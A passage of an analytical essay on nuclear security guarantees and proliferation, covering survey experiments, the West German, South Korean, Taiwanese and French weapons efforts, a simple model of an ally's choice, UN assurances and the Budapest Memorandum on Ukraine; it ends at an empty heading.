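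Sukin has tested the idea with survey experiments in South Korea and then in the United Kingdom. In the British experiment, 1,233 people took part online between 26 April and 19 May 2021. They imagined that Russia had invaded a NATO member, using either nuclear or conventional weapons. Most also read that British military officials said an American response was either "very likely" or "very unlikely", and that it would involve either nuclear weapons or conventional bombs. Sukin assigned these details at random. A control group read only about the Russian attack. Everyone then said whether they approved of further investment in British nuclear weapons.

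| What respondents read about the American response | Approved of more nuclear investment |
|---|---|
| Nuclear, very likely | 36% |
| Nuclear, very unlikely | 33% |
| Conventional, very likely | 30% |

Approval of national nuclear weapons was slightly higher when an American nuclear response was likely than when it was unlikely, by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points across Sukin's statistical models. It was also 5.4 to 8.6 points higher than among those who expected a conventional response. If people saw American protection as a substitute for national weapons, a likely nuclear response should have lowered approval. Sukin concludes that credible nuclear guarantees can backfire, and that promises of conventional defence may reassure allies better.

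The sample is too small to support much confidence in this result. Judging by the published standard errors, a gap of 3 points or more between the "likely" and "unlikely" nuclear groups would arise by chance roughly four times in ten, and the true effect could be a fall of about 4 points. The main test, of whether credibility matters differently for nuclear and conventional promises, was significant at the 5 per cent level only in the model with the most control variables. Party loyalty made a far bigger difference, with Labour supporters about 19 to 25 points less likely to approve than Conservatives. The experiment gives reason to doubt that more credibility always reassures, but it does not show that more credibility backfires.

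Sukin's evidence on why a guarantee might backfire is more suggestive. Among her British respondents, 51 per cent trusted the United States with nuclear weapons only a little or not at all, and 58 per cent expected it to use them some day. Whether Russia had used nuclear weapons in the scenario made no significant difference, which counts against the idea that any mention of nuclear war raises support for a bigger arsenal. But Britain already has nuclear weapons, and approving more spending on them is a much smaller step than wanting to leave the NPT and build a first one. South Korea is the better place to study support for that larger step, although survey respondents there do not face the sanctions it might bring.

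### What allied officials say they would do

A survey of foreign-policy officials and experts examined the older fear, abandonment. Between November 2023 and March 2024, 110 people from sixteen European NATO members without nuclear weapons took part anonymously. Half worked or had worked in government. They rated their support for their own country acquiring nuclear weapons from 1 to 5, then rated it again for several imagined situations.

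| Situation | Average support (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| As things stood | 1.9 |
| Their country doubles its defence spending over five years | 2.06 |
| The United States will not defend them unless they spend more | 2.18 |
| The United States will not defend them, or withdraws all its troops from their country | 2.35 |

The pattern suggests that these officials and experts cared more about being abandoned than about paying for their own defence. They reacted less strongly to a threat that an ally could avoid by spending more than to a refusal to defend the ally whatever it did. They expected their governments to react similarly. For an American president who wants allies to spend more, this is an argument for stating conditions they can meet.

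None of the situations brought support for nuclear weapons close to a majority. At the outset, 76 per cent of respondents were opposed, and Lithuania was the only country where the average response was as high as neutral. Yet nearly half named the American alliance as the most important reason their government was not seeking nuclear weapons. Losing the alliance might therefore have been expected to raise support by more than half a point, but respondents also often cited international norms and national identity, which an American withdrawal would leave in place.

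These answers may even exaggerate the danger, because warning that one's country might build its own bomb is a way to bargain for American protection. On the other hand, the 110 respondents, about seven in each of sixteen countries, were not a representative sample, and they answered before Trump's second term. The American troop reductions of 2026 are only partial, but they are closer to the withdrawal that alarmed these respondents than to a demand for higher spending.

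South Korean elites were more supportive from the start. In a survey Victor Cha published in 2024, 53 per cent opposed a national nuclear arsenal, but a majority said they would support one if that November's US election brought back an "America First" policy of disparaging allies and seeking retrenchment. Trump won the election, so South Korea has since had the opportunity to act on that view.

### Opinion and programmes in South Korea and Japan

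For years, opinion polls have found that most South Koreans want their country to have its own nuclear weapons, while most people in Japan have remained opposed. Both governments have nonetheless stayed in the NPT and continued to rely on the United States.

The South Korean debate entered official politics in January 2023, when President Yoon spoke about a national nuclear arsenal. Ryu (2025) expected Trump's doubts about the nuclear umbrella to continue in his second term, and warned that withdrawing American troops could drive Seoul to seek the bomb. Yoon's successor, Lee Jae-myung, took the opposite position from Yoon, saying in Washington in August 2025 that South Korea would abide by the NPT.

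Lee's government has still moved closer to the technology. In November 2025 the United States approved South Korea's plan to build nuclear-powered submarines and said it would support a process leading to civilian uranium enrichment and spent-fuel reprocessing. Enrichment and reprocessing plants can produce material for reactors or bombs, so they could shorten the time South Korea would need to build a weapon if it decided to.

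Japan already has this technology and a large stock of plutonium. Since 1967 its governments have pledged not to possess nuclear weapons, make them or allow them into the country. Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister in October 2025, had earlier questioned the pledge to keep them out. That December a security policy official in her office told reporters that Japan should possess nuclear weapons. The government responded that its policy had not changed.

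On Singh and Way's scale, an official's remark or a favourable poll does not count as exploring nuclear weapons, let alone pursuing them. Civilian enrichment counts only if a government connects it to a weapons option. The scale can therefore miss a country that stays within the Non-Proliferation Treaty while reducing the time it would need to leave the treaty and build a weapon. This gives a guarantor reason to watch what an ally builds at least as closely as what its public wants.

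Public opinion may also matter less than it seems because poll questions seldom spell out the consequences of seeking nuclear weapons (*K* in the earlier model of the ally's choice). For a trading country such as South Korea, these could include sanctions and the loss of the alliance itself. Even a government that has come to doubt American help may find them too severe.

### The adversary's bomb

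Most of the studies cover only what the protected state did. Bohner (2013), an American naval officer writing at the Air War College, argues in *The Inadvertent Effect of Assurance on Nuclear Proliferation* that protecting an ally can push its adversary towards nuclear weapons, and that the ally then feels less safe and asks for more protection. If this happens often, a guarantee could keep one country from building a bomb and cause another to build one, and a comparison of protected and unprotected states would show only the first effect.

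Bohner's examples do not establish that protecting one state leads its rivals to seek nuclear weapons. He suggests that the 1960 American security treaty with Japan and the military planning that followed may have spurred China's nuclear effort, which led to a first test in October 1964. But China had decided to build a bomb in January 1955. The American defence treaty with Taiwan, signed in December 1954, fits his argument better, although the United States was also making nuclear threats against China in that period. His other main example is the American offer of civilian nuclear cooperation to India in 2005, after which Pakistan demanded the same terms. That offer was not a promise to defend India, and Pakistan had already tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

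The mechanism is still plausible, because an adversary cannot be sure that forces sent to defend its neighbour will never be used to attack. To measure the effect, researchers would have to count adversaries' nuclear programmes as well as allies', and separate the guarantee's influence from that of the hostility that led to it.

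## What stopped West Germany, South Korea and Taiwan, and why not France?

The United States had promised to defend West Germany, South Korea, Taiwan and France when they worked towards a nuclear weapon, and only France built one. Statistical comparisons can't separate allies that felt safe from allies that feared losing their protector, so the evidence has to come from the history of each effort.

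If the guarantee satisfied an ally's need for security, the ally should have sought a bomb when the guarantee weakened and lost interest once the guarantor repaired it. If coercion stopped the ally, the records should contain threats to withdraw protection, money or reactor fuel, and evidence that the ally gave in because of them. The political scientist Gene Gerzhoy has argued that threats of abandonment worked on West Germany, and Nicholas Miller has argued that the threat of American sanctions has held allies back, especially since the 1970s.

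Debs and Monteiro (2016), in *Nuclear Politics*, ask instead whether a state had both the willingness and the opportunity to build a bomb. A state is willing only if it faces a threat serious enough to make the bomb worth having, and it has the opportunity only if it can get through the years of building one without an enemy attacking first. They quote a Brazilian navy minister who saw no such threat: "Building an atomic bomb here would be stupid. We have no threats."

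Lanoszka (2018), in *Atomic Assurance*, tells all four histories, partly from government archives, and thinks that scholars have given American coercion too much credit.

### West Germany

A war between NATO and the Soviet Union would probably have begun in West Germany. The nuclear strikes simulated in a 1955 NATO exercise would have killed or wounded more than five million West Germans. The country promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its soil, and it joined NATO the next year. Its chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, saw the American troops in the country as the main sign that the United States would defend it.

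President Eisenhower wanted to rely more on nuclear weapons and less on expensive soldiers. In July 1956 the *New York Times* reported that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff hoped to cut the US Army by a third. The administration tried to dispel the rumour, but Adenauer wrote to the secretary of state that Europe was "losing confidence in the reliability of the United States". That autumn he predicted that American troops would leave Germany within four years. In October he appointed Franz Josef Strauss, his minister for atomic affairs, as defence minister, and by December 1957 West Germany had joined France and Italy in a secret project to develop nuclear weapons. The project did not break the letter of the 1954 promise because the work would take place abroad.

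De Gaulle ended the project in June 1958, soon after he returned to power. West Germany did not start another, but it kept the option of building nuclear weapons. Adenauer told Kennedy that the 1954 promise was binding only while circumstances stayed the same. His successors resisted early drafts of the NPT and built a large civilian nuclear industry. In 1970 George Quester estimated that within several years West German power reactors could produce enough plutonium for 200 bombs a year.

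So a French president ended West Germany's only weapons project, not an American threat. Coercion could still explain why West Germany signed the NPT in November 1969. Gerzhoy cites a warning that Walt Rostow, President Johnson's national security adviser, gave Rainer Barzel, a leading Christian Democrat, in February 1968. Rostow said that if West Germany refused to sign and built its own weapons, it would "tear apart the Alliance" and might well be destroyed. Lanoszka doubts that the threat made much difference. Barzel seems to have left it out of his report to Chancellor Kurt Kiesinger, West Germany had already decided against its own bomb, and Kiesinger never signed the treaty.

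The United States had also struggled to get West Germany to offset the cost of American troops there by buying American weapons. The defence secretary, Robert McNamara, warned that the troops could not stay otherwise. In the first year of a 1964 agreement worth $1.14 billion, West Germany paid $267 million. This dispute was over defence budgets, so it is only indirect evidence of what a threat to withdraw troops could have achieved over nuclear weapons.

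Lanoszka attributes the signature mainly to a change of government. Willy Brandt became chancellor in October 1969 and signed the treaty within weeks. He wanted better relations with the Soviet bloc, whose leaders would not trust West Germany while it refused to sign. The superpowers had already made the treaty easier to accept by limiting it to 25 years and letting European inspectors check West German plants. The Nixon administration mostly stayed out of the debate, and according to one American document, this "absence of pressure" calmed German opposition. The West German parliament ratified the treaty in 1975.

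Yet West German leaders did not need Rostow to tell them that they could lose American protection. Brandt warned that nobody would be prepared to defend the country if it refused to sign. His adviser Egon Bahr worried about straining relations with "our protector, the United States". Lanoszka accepts that the alliance limited West Germany's choices in this way, but he calls the pressure diffuse and distinguishes it from deliberate coercion. The distinction matters less than he suggests, because an unspoken risk of losing protection can influence a government much as an open threat would.

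Debs and Monteiro's explanation also has some support. The historian Marc Trachtenberg argues that Khrushchev began the Berlin crisis in 1958 because he feared that West Germany would get access to nuclear weapons. If Trachtenberg is right, a West German weapons programme would have provoked the Soviet Union long before it produced a usable arsenal, and West Germany would have needed American troops to protect it in the meantime.

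### South Korea

South Korea had a defence treaty with the United States, and it hosted about 61,000 American troops and American nuclear weapons. North Korea had stronger conventional forces and was allied with China and the Soviet Union. In January 1968 North Korean commandos tried to kill President Park Chung-hee at his residence. Park asked an American envoy to promise automatic retaliation for any similar attack. The envoy refused, but Park still did not start a nuclear weapons programme.

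By then South Korea was fighting alongside the United States in Vietnam, where it had about 50,000 troops at one point. Its leaders believed this would keep American troops in Korea. In August 1969 Nixon told Park that "we will not reduce commitments", but within months he instructed Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, to halve the American presence. In 1970 he announced that one of the two American divisions would be withdrawn, leaving about 40,000 troops. Vice President Spiro Agnew then said all of them would leave within five years. That August, South Korea set up two agencies to examine whether it could build nuclear weapons, and a weapons programme began in 1972. South Korea arranged to get a reactor from Canada, a design for a reprocessing plant from France and fuel facilities from Belgium.

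The number of American nuclear weapons in South Korea did not change during the withdrawal. Lanoszka takes this as evidence that allies judge a guarantee more by the troops in their region than by the nuclear weapons behind it. The timing supports him, but he concedes there is no direct evidence that the withdrawal caused the nuclear decision. Nixon's approach to China also alarmed Park.

American officials discovered South Korea's nuclear weapons programme by the end of 1974, a few months after India tested a nuclear device made with the help of a Canadian reactor. The Ford administration threatened to stop government-backed loans for South Korea's second nuclear power plant and pressed the foreign suppliers to withdraw. The American ambassador, Richard Sneider, asked whether South Korea was prepared to jeopardise its "vital partnership" with the United States. South Korea ratified the NPT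 in 1975, and the French and Belgian contracts later fell through.

South Korea was especially vulnerable because of its energy supply. By the early 1970s it imported more than half of its energy, up from less than a tenth, and it planned to replace some of the imports with nuclear power. The reactors that suited it best ran on low-enriched uranium, and the United States was almost the only seller outside the communist countries. The weapons programme was also at an early stage, so Park had little to give up.

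It is less clear whether the United States threatened to end the alliance. Accounts based on later interviews suggest that Kissinger and other senior officials did, but Lanoszka found no document from the time containing an unambiguous threat to do so. The British ambassador recorded, however, that Sneider had orders to tell Park that the Americans would "cut off all economic assistance and withdraw their nuclear weapons from Korea". Withdrawing the weapons would have removed part of South Korea's protection even if the treaty survived. Ford also assured Park that American troops would stay, and his administration held back from further changes to their deployment. The United States was therefore repairing the guarantee while it applied pressure, and either the reassurance or the pressure could have persuaded Park.

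Bleek and Lorber chose South Korea as their example of a guarantee restraining an ally, and this second half of the story fits their argument. But South Korea had the guarantee throughout, even while it was trying to build a bomb.

Jimmy Carter put the settlement at risk by promising during his election campaign to withdraw American troops from South Korea. In November 1976, the month Carter was elected, Park reportedly told an adviser to develop the whole nuclear industry "without making much noise". A new institute for reprocessing and fuel research opened the next month. In May 1977 Carter ordered American ground troops to leave by 1982. That year a South Korean nuclear scientist told American diplomats that the United States could prevent a weapons programme by giving his country the same nuclear umbrella as Japan. This baffled the ambassador, since South Korea already had one, but the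 planned withdrawal had apparently made even well-informed South Koreans doubt it.

Carter wanted American officials to warn Park that any move towards nuclear weapons would end the security relationship. Lanoszka thinks this threat was empty, because Carter was already planning to remove much of the protection that Park would lose. Carter eventually dropped the planned troop withdrawal. It is uncertain whether South Korea resumed work on weapons in these years, but its scientists broke international safeguards with plutonium and enrichment experiments in the 1980s, after Park's death.

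### Taiwan

Taiwan's main fear was China, which tested its first nuclear weapon in 1964. Taiwan had a defence treaty with the United States, but Chiang Kai-shek expected the Americans to seek better relations with China, and American military support was declining by the end of the decade. In June 1966 the American embassy reported that Chiang was pursuing an atomic weapon over the objections of his vice minister of defence, who thought it beyond Taiwan's means. Serious work on the programme began in 1967. Taiwan bought a reactor from Canada that could produce at least ten kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a year, and looked abroad for a plant to extract the plutonium from the spent fuel.

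American officials blocked one part of Taiwan's effort after another. They persuaded West Germany to stop the sale of a reprocessing plant. In 1974 the CIA judged that Taiwan was running its nuclear programme "with a weapon option clearly in mind" and could make a device in about five years. The Ford administration demanded that Taiwan stop, and Taiwan promised to. Inspectors later found parts of the reactor outside international monitoring. The Carter administration demanded that Taiwan hand over its plutonium and give up any work that could lead to weapons material, and Taiwan agreed. In the summer of 1978 the United States found and closed a secret uranium enrichment programme.

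Miller thinks Taiwan continued its nuclear programme for so long because it did not know how severely the United States would punish it. A 1976 US law, which took effect in August 1977, cut off aid to countries whose enrichment activities broke international rules. Miller says Taiwanese officials stopped once they understood the penalties. Lanoszka objects that the United States discovered Taiwan's secret enrichment programme within a year of the law taking effect, and another secret project about a decade later. He credits American intelligence instead.

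The final episode suggests that the United States needed both intelligence and leverage. By the 1980s Taiwan was building a small facility for reprocessing experiments. Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy director of Taiwan's nuclear research institute and an American informant, defected in 1988 and revealed the work, including the facility's location. The United States then made Taiwan give up its reactor by threatening to stop shipments of the heavy water the reactor needed.

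The defence treaty had ended almost a decade earlier, so the United States could not have won this concession by threatening to cancel it. Taiwan's persistence also suggests that fear of a preventive attack is not enough to keep a vulnerable state from trying to build nuclear weapons, though that fear may help explain why Taiwan worked slowly and in secret.

### France

France began working towards a bomb even though it was a NATO member under American protection. Its government set up groups to plan a nuclear weapon at the end of 1954, four years before de Gaulle returned to power. Its military leaders had concluded that only countries with their own nuclear weapons would keep any independence in defence or much say in allied plans. They had also seen the United States decline to use nuclear weapons to help them in Indochina. During the Suez crisis of 1956, the United States forced Britain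 and France to abandon their invasion of Egypt. De Gaulle sped up the programme, and France tested its first weapon in the Algerian desert in February 1960.

The satisfaction explanation fits France poorly. De Gaulle doubted the American promise, as he later told Kennedy. But even a fully trusted promise to defend French territory would not have given France a say in allied nuclear plans or American support in its colonial wars.

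Lanoszka attributes France's success to its economic and technological independence, and compares France with Britain. Britain's economy grew about half as fast as France's between 1950 and 1973, and Britain came to depend on American missiles to deliver its warheads. Some of President Johnson's advisers wanted to use that weakness to press Britain to give up its nuclear force, but he decided against it. France developed its own weapons, and by 1965 it was exchanging its surplus dollars for American gold, so it could put pressure on the United States.

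This better explains why the United States could not make France give up its weapons in the 1960s than why France managed to build them. In the 1950s the wars in Indochina and Algeria were draining French reserves, and the United States might have been able to exploit that. But the NPT did not yet exist, nor did the American laws that later punished nuclear programmes. Dalton (2026), in *“Friendly” Nuclear Proliferation and its Discontents*, notes that Britain and France overcame American resistance well before these rules were in place.

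France also had a safer position than the other three. West Germany, where a large American army was stationed, lay between France and the Soviet forces. An attack to stop the French programme would have risked a war with NATO, and the United States could hardly have defended West Germany while leaving France exposed. France therefore had little reason to fear that it would lose American protection by building a bomb. It remained a member of the alliance even after de Gaulle withdrew it from NATO's military command in 1966.

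### Why stopping an ally is harder than keeping it from starting

Lanoszka concludes from these and other cases that alliances are better at preventing nuclear programmes than at reversing them. A government that has started one has usually accepted the risks. The guarantor also has to restore the ally's trust, even though the cause of the damage may remain, such as a shortage of money or a new policy towards the adversary. He thinks a guarantor has its best chance when the ally depends on it economically and technologically, particularly when it can withhold something the nuclear programme itself needs.

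He may underestimate how much the United States achieved. He counts unsafeguarded efforts to acquire enrichment or reprocessing as proliferation-related behaviour, even when a state has no weapons programme, so West Germany in the 1960s counts as an American failure. American policy succeeded in three of the four countries if the narrower test is whether they built a bomb.

His claim about troops also needs qualifying. A 1967 agreement allowed the United States to withdraw 35,000 military personnel from West Germany, which signed the NPT two years later. Norway, which bordered the Soviet Union, refused to host American bases and showed little interest in a bomb. Australia fits his claim better, because it had an American promise but no American forces to back it, and it tried to obtain nuclear weapons until a new government gave up the effort for mostly domestic reasons. A sudden withdrawal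 seems more dangerous than a small number of troops.

### A guarantee the guarantor can take away

Lanoszka raises a puzzle about Gerzhoy's argument. If an ally wants a bomb because it fears abandonment, a threat to abandon it should only make it want the bomb more. The earlier model of the ally's choice suggests an answer. In that model, the ally wants a bomb if its expected loss from relying on the promise, *a*(1 − *q*)*L*, is greater than its expected loss from building one, *K*. If the guarantor will leave when the ally builds, the ally would lack the help it might have received until the bomb is ready. If *b* is the chance of an attack during those years, this adds *bqL* to the expected loss from building, and the ally builds only if *a*(1 − *q*)*L* is greater than *K* + *bqL*.

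The added cost grows with *q*, the chance that the guarantor would help. So the more an ally believes in a guarantee, the more it has to fear from losing it. The table uses *a* = 0.1, *b* = 0.05, *L* = 100 and *K* = 2.

| What happens if the ally builds a bomb | Chance of help (*q*) above which it does without one |
|---|---|
| The guarantor does nothing | 80% |
| The guarantor leaves | 53% |
| The guarantor stays but imposes sanctions costing 3 | 50% |
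| The guarantor leaves and imposes the sanctions | 33% |

An ally that sees a 90 per cent chance of being defended does not want a bomb. At 70 per cent it wants a bomb, but the threat of losing the guarantee stops it from building one. At 40 per cent it will build one unless the guarantor also imposes sanctions. The guarantee therefore works partly by reassuring the ally and partly because the guarantor can withdraw it. Threats to cut off money and reactor fuel matter most when trust is low, because losing them hurts the ally even if it doesn't expect to be defended. This would explain why the United States could still influence Taiwan in 1988.

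The calculation assumes that the ally will keep the guarantee if it gives up the bomb. But a threat to leave may convince the ally that the guarantor wants to leave in any case, which is Pauly's assurance dilemma again. Ford avoided this in South Korea by promising to keep American troops there. Carter threatened to end the relationship while planning to withdraw the troops anyway.

### Would the United States still apply the pressure?

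American governments have not always put non-proliferation first. Lanoszka points out that the campaign against Taiwan's programme also served the American aim of improving relations with China. But in the 1980s the United States overlooked Pakistan's nuclear programme because it wanted Pakistani help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan. Dalton adds that Pakistan's programme later supplied technology to North Korea, Iran and Libya, and that some American officials now worry that Pakistan is developing missiles to deter the United States.

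Dalton writes that people in Sweden and Ukraine are also publicly debating whether to acquire nuclear weapons. If an American ally decided to build them, he writes, the United States would have to choose between tolerating the weapons to preserve the alliance and imposing mandatory sanctions that could mean abandoning the ally. Some American and allied commentators favour tolerating the weapons because, they argue, nuclear-armed allies could defend themselves, which would cost the United States less and let it concentrate on China.

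Dalton rejects this view. He expects American forces stationed near a nuclear-armed ally would still be targets in its wars, and that the United States would have less control over how those wars developed. He is more confident than Lanoszka that past threats to withdraw protection or impose sanctions worked, but he thinks the power of such threats "has waned". He thinks allies have probably already taken American abandonment into account in their decisions about nuclear weapons. In the model, an ally that has done so has a low *q*, and a threat to withdraw the guarantee adds little to the cost of a bomb.

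The threat to abandon an ally that builds a bomb may have become easier to believe even as it has become less effective, because an American leader who already considers allies a burden might well carry it out. Dalton suggests that for some Americans, ending the commitment could be the main attraction of letting an ally arm. The ally would then face years of danger alone before it had an arsenal that could survive an attack, which he puts at perhaps 100 weapons or more. China could also punish it heavily without using force. China has already restricted tourism to South Korea and mineral exports to Japan over matters that probably harmed it far less than a South Korean or Japanese bomb would.

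Dalton wants the United States and its allies to state openly that American protection and economic cooperation depend on the allies' staying non-nuclear, and to spell out what would happen if one of them built a bomb. That could make the penalty more certain, but it would not restore an ally's trust in the protection it would be giving up. The United States may also be weakening its economic leverage. In the 1970s it worked to keep reprocessing technology out of South Korea, but its 2025 offer to support civilian enrichment and reprocessing there could help the country make its own reactor fuel. South Korea would then have less to lose if the United States stopped supplying fuel.

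## What were promises to states outside alliances worth?

About 150 countries have neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear guarantee. When the NPT opened for signature in 1968, many of them wanted some protection in exchange for agreeing not to acquire nuclear weapons. The nuclear powers first offered positive assurances of help against a nuclear attack, and later added negative assurances that they would not launch one themselves.

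### Promises of help from the Security Council

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 255 (1968)* recognised that a nuclear attack on a non-nuclear state would require Council members to act immediately, above all those with nuclear weapons. It also welcomed the intention of "certain States", namely the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, to help any NPT member that suffered or faced such an attack. Ten members voted in favour and none against, but Algeria, Brazil, France, India and Pakistan abstained. India's main fear was China, and to qualify for this help it would have had to join a treaty that let China keep its nuclear weapons. India and Pakistan never joined, and both later built nuclear weapons.

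The Council gave more detail on 11 April 1995 in Resolution 984 (*Security assurances*, 1995). The vote came six days before a conference on extending the NPT, and *Security Council Gives Assurances in Case of Nuclear Attack* (Aita, 1995) reported that the two were linked. If someone attacked or threatened an NPT member with nuclear weapons, the nuclear powers on the Council would raise the matter at once and seek help for the victim. The Council could investigate and try to settle the dispute. It also invited other states to send medical, technical, scientific or humanitarian aid, and said it would recommend procedures for claiming compensation from the aggressor.

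Neither resolution commits anyone to fight, and much of the promised help would arrive only after a nuclear attack. The five nuclear-weapon states under the NPT are also the Security Council's five permanent members, so any of them could veto Council help for a country it had attacked.

### Promises not to use nuclear weapons

The five nuclear powers also renewed their negative assurances in 1995. China promised not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against a non-nuclear state under any circumstances, and Hiroshima Prefecture (2026) records that China repeated this promise in June 2025. The other four limited theirs to NPT members and made an exception for a state that attacked them or their allies together with a nuclear power. In 2010 the United States dropped that exception and instead required the other state to comply with its non-proliferation obligations. American officials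 said at the time that this excluded Iran and North Korea from the assurance.

Many non-nuclear states want a treaty instead, because a government can change a declaration whenever it likes. According to *Negative security assurances*, a fact sheet from the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva had a committee on the subject every year from 1983 to 1994 and again in 1998, without result. Pakistan has brought a resolution on the subject to the General Assembly every year since 1990. In 2011, 120 countries voted for it and 57 abstained. Some regions do have binding promises. The first covered Latin America and the Caribbean, which had declared themselves free of nuclear weapons by treaty, and the United States accepted it with an exception like the one above.

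NATO members have traditionally abstained on Pakistan's resolution. Yet Germany, Japan, South Korea and several other American allies were among the thirteen countries behind the Stockholm Initiative on Nuclear Disarmament's *Steps to strengthen negative security assurances to non-nuclear-weapon States* (2025). These allies would lose little from stronger assurances, because the adversaries they most fear have nuclear weapons and so would not be covered.

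A more basic limit of negative assurances is that they cover only nuclear weapons, and a treaty on the same terms would not change that. None of the five powers has used a nuclear weapon in breach of these assurances, but a country can lose its territory or government to conventional forces.

### What Ukraine had, and what it asked for

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, Ukraine had about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads on its territory, for 176 intercontinental missiles and several dozen bombers. It also had a few thousand shorter-range weapons, which went to Russia by May 1992. Ukraine took over administering the strategic forces, and in 1993 its parliament claimed ownership of the weapons. But Moscow still held the codes needed to launch the missiles.

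Ukraine's leaders had declared before independence that the country would not keep nuclear weapons, but they became more hesitant as Russian politicians disputed its borders. In July 1993 the Russian parliament declared Sevastopol, the naval port in Crimea, to be a Russian city. Ukraine wanted security guarantees and payment for the uranium in the warheads. In January 1994 the American, Russian and Ukrainian presidents agreed that Ukraine would send the warheads to Russia in exchange for reactor fuel and American aid. The last warhead left in June 1996.

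The United States would not give Ukraine the kind of commitment it had given its NATO allies, so its negotiators insisted on the word "assurances", which they thought implied less than "guarantees". Russian and Ukrainian each use one word for both, so the title of the Budapest Memorandum has "assurances" in English and "guarantees" in the other two languages, and all three texts are equally valid. A Hungarian newspaper reported at the time that Ukraine had received "security guarantees", according to the Blinken OSA Archivum's *Nuclear Disarmament and the Budapest Memorandum*. The choice of word matters less than the clauses, which are the same in every language and do not oblige anyone to defend Ukraine.

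### The memorandum clause by clause

Ukraine, Russia, Britain and the United States signed the *Memorandum on security assurances in connection with Ukraine’s accession* on 5 December 1994. Russia, Britain and the United States made the first five promises to Ukraine, and all four countries made the sixth.

| Clause | Promise | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | To respect Ukraine's independence, sovereignty and existing borders | Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and claimed four more regions in 2022 |
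| 2 | Not to threaten or use force against Ukraine's territory or independence, and never to use weapons against it except in self-defence or as the UN Charter allows | Russia used force in 2014 and invaded in 2022 |
| 3 | Not to use economic coercion to subordinate Ukraine's sovereign rights to their own interests | Russia blocked Ukrainian goods in 2013, when Ukraine was about to sign an agreement with the European Union |
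| 4 | To seek immediate Security Council action to help Ukraine if it suffers or faces aggression "in which nuclear weapons are used" | Nobody has used nuclear weapons, though Russia has threatened to |
| 5 | Not to use nuclear weapons against a non-nuclear NPT member, unless it attacks them or their allies together with a nuclear power | Kept so far |
| 6 | To consult if a question arises about these commitments | Russia stayed away from the talks in 2014 |

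In each of the first five clauses, the three powers "reaffirm" a commitment. They had already accepted most of these commitments under the UN Charter, the 1975 Helsinki agreement on European security, and their earlier assurances to NPT members. The only new commitment was to consult. Ukraine did gain a document that applied these general rules to it by name and covered the borders that Russian politicians had questioned.

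Clause 4 covers only aggression involving nuclear weapons, though it can be misread as a promise to act against any aggression. Its wording closely follows Resolution 255, in which the condition about nuclear weapons applies to both attacks and threats. A conventional invasion therefore does not trigger the clause. Russian nuclear threats might, but Britain and the United States would only have to ask the Security Council for help, which Russia could veto.

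### The invasions of 2014 and 2022

Russian troops seized Crimea in February and March 2014, and Russia then armed and supported separatists in eastern Ukraine. Ukraine called for consultations under clause 6. British, American and Ukrainian ministers met in Paris on 5 March, but Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, did not join them. On 4 March, President Vladimir Putin had argued that a revolution in Kyiv might have created a new state, with which Russia had signed nothing. Lavrov later claimed that Russia had only promised not to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine. The text rules out both arguments, because Russia made its promises to the country, not to a particular government, and clauses 1 and 2 also apply to conventional force.

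Britain and the United States responded with sanctions and limited aid. They had not broken the memorandum, which required them only to show restraint themselves, consult and, in a nuclear case, appeal to the Security Council. In October 2014 Ukraine registered the memorandum with the United Nations as an international agreement. This may have strengthened its legal argument against Russia, but it could not add a duty to fight.

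In February 2022, President Volodymyr Zelensky called for consultations again and warned that if they failed, Ukraine would have reason to doubt everything it had agreed in 1994. Russia began its full-scale invasion days later, on 24 February, and vetoed a Security Council resolution against it the next day. The United States and its allies then sent Ukraine far more weapons than the memorandum required, but no troops to fight.

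Russia has also made it easier for itself to reinterpret the one promise it has kept. In November 2024 it changed its nuclear doctrine to treat an attack by a non-nuclear state that has a nuclear power's support as a joint attack by both. Ukraine fights with American, British and French weapons, so Russia could claim that Ukraine falls under the exception in clause 5. In June 2025, when a reporter asked about a possible Ukrainian "dirty bomb", Putin said that Russia's response would be catastrophic for Ukraine. The next day, former president Dmitry Medvedev spoke of using a tactical nuclear weapon.

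### Could Ukraine have kept a deterrent?

The American political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 1993 that Ukraine should keep nuclear weapons. He thought Russia might try to reconquer Ukraine, that Ukraine could not defend itself against a nuclear-armed Russia with conventional forces alone, and that no country, including the United States, would give it a meaningful guarantee. He concluded that only a Ukrainian nuclear deterrent could keep the peace. He also predicted, wrongly, that Ukraine would keep its weapons whatever other countries did. Steven Miller replied in the same issue that a Ukrainian arsenal would be more likely to provoke Russia than to deter it, and would damage Ukraine's relations with the West.

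Mearsheimer was right about the danger and the lack of a guarantee, but the arsenal might not have protected Ukraine, which first had to gain control of it. In *Inheriting the Bomb* (2022), the Ukrainian-born historian Mariana Budjeryn shows that Ukraine had a real nuclear option, with skilled engineers and a factory that had built some of the Soviet Union's largest missiles. But it had no plant for making warheads and could not produce the uranium or plutonium for new ones. Its missiles were designed to reach the United States and were badly suited to hitting western Russia. Its bombers carried cruise missiles with a more useful range, but the bombers would have been easy to destroy on their airfields.

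In *Nuclear Weapons, Military Alliances, and the Fall-Out of the Russo-Ukrainian War* (Japan Up Close, 2023), Lanoszka agrees that Ukraine "never had a proper nuclear deterrent". But the evidence that Ukraine had no usable weapons in 1991 is much stronger than the evidence that it could never have had any. Given several years, its engineers might have replaced the launch controls and adapted some of the weapons. Russia would have known what they were doing and might have attacked before they finished.

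In the earlier model of an ally's choice, a state should do without a bomb if *a*(1 − *q*)*L* is less than *K*, where *a* is the chance of an attack, *q* the chance of being helped, *L* the loss an attack would cause, and *K* the cost of having a bomb. The memorandum promised Ukraine no military help, so *q* was close to zero, and disarming made sense only if *aL* was less than *K*. With *L* at 100 and *K* at 5, Ukraine should have disarmed if it put the chance of a Russian attack below 5 per cent. With *K* at 30, it should have disarmed even if it thought the chance was one in four.

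In the early 1990s *K* was probably high, because Ukraine's economy was collapsing, it needed Western aid and recognition, and the United States and Russia both wanted the weapons gone. Mearsheimer thought *a* was high as well. Russia's promises could have justified disarming by lowering *a*, but Ukraine had no way to make Russia keep them. The bargain was weak because Ukraine's disarmament was permanent and Russia could break its promises once it was stronger.

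### New promises to Ukraine

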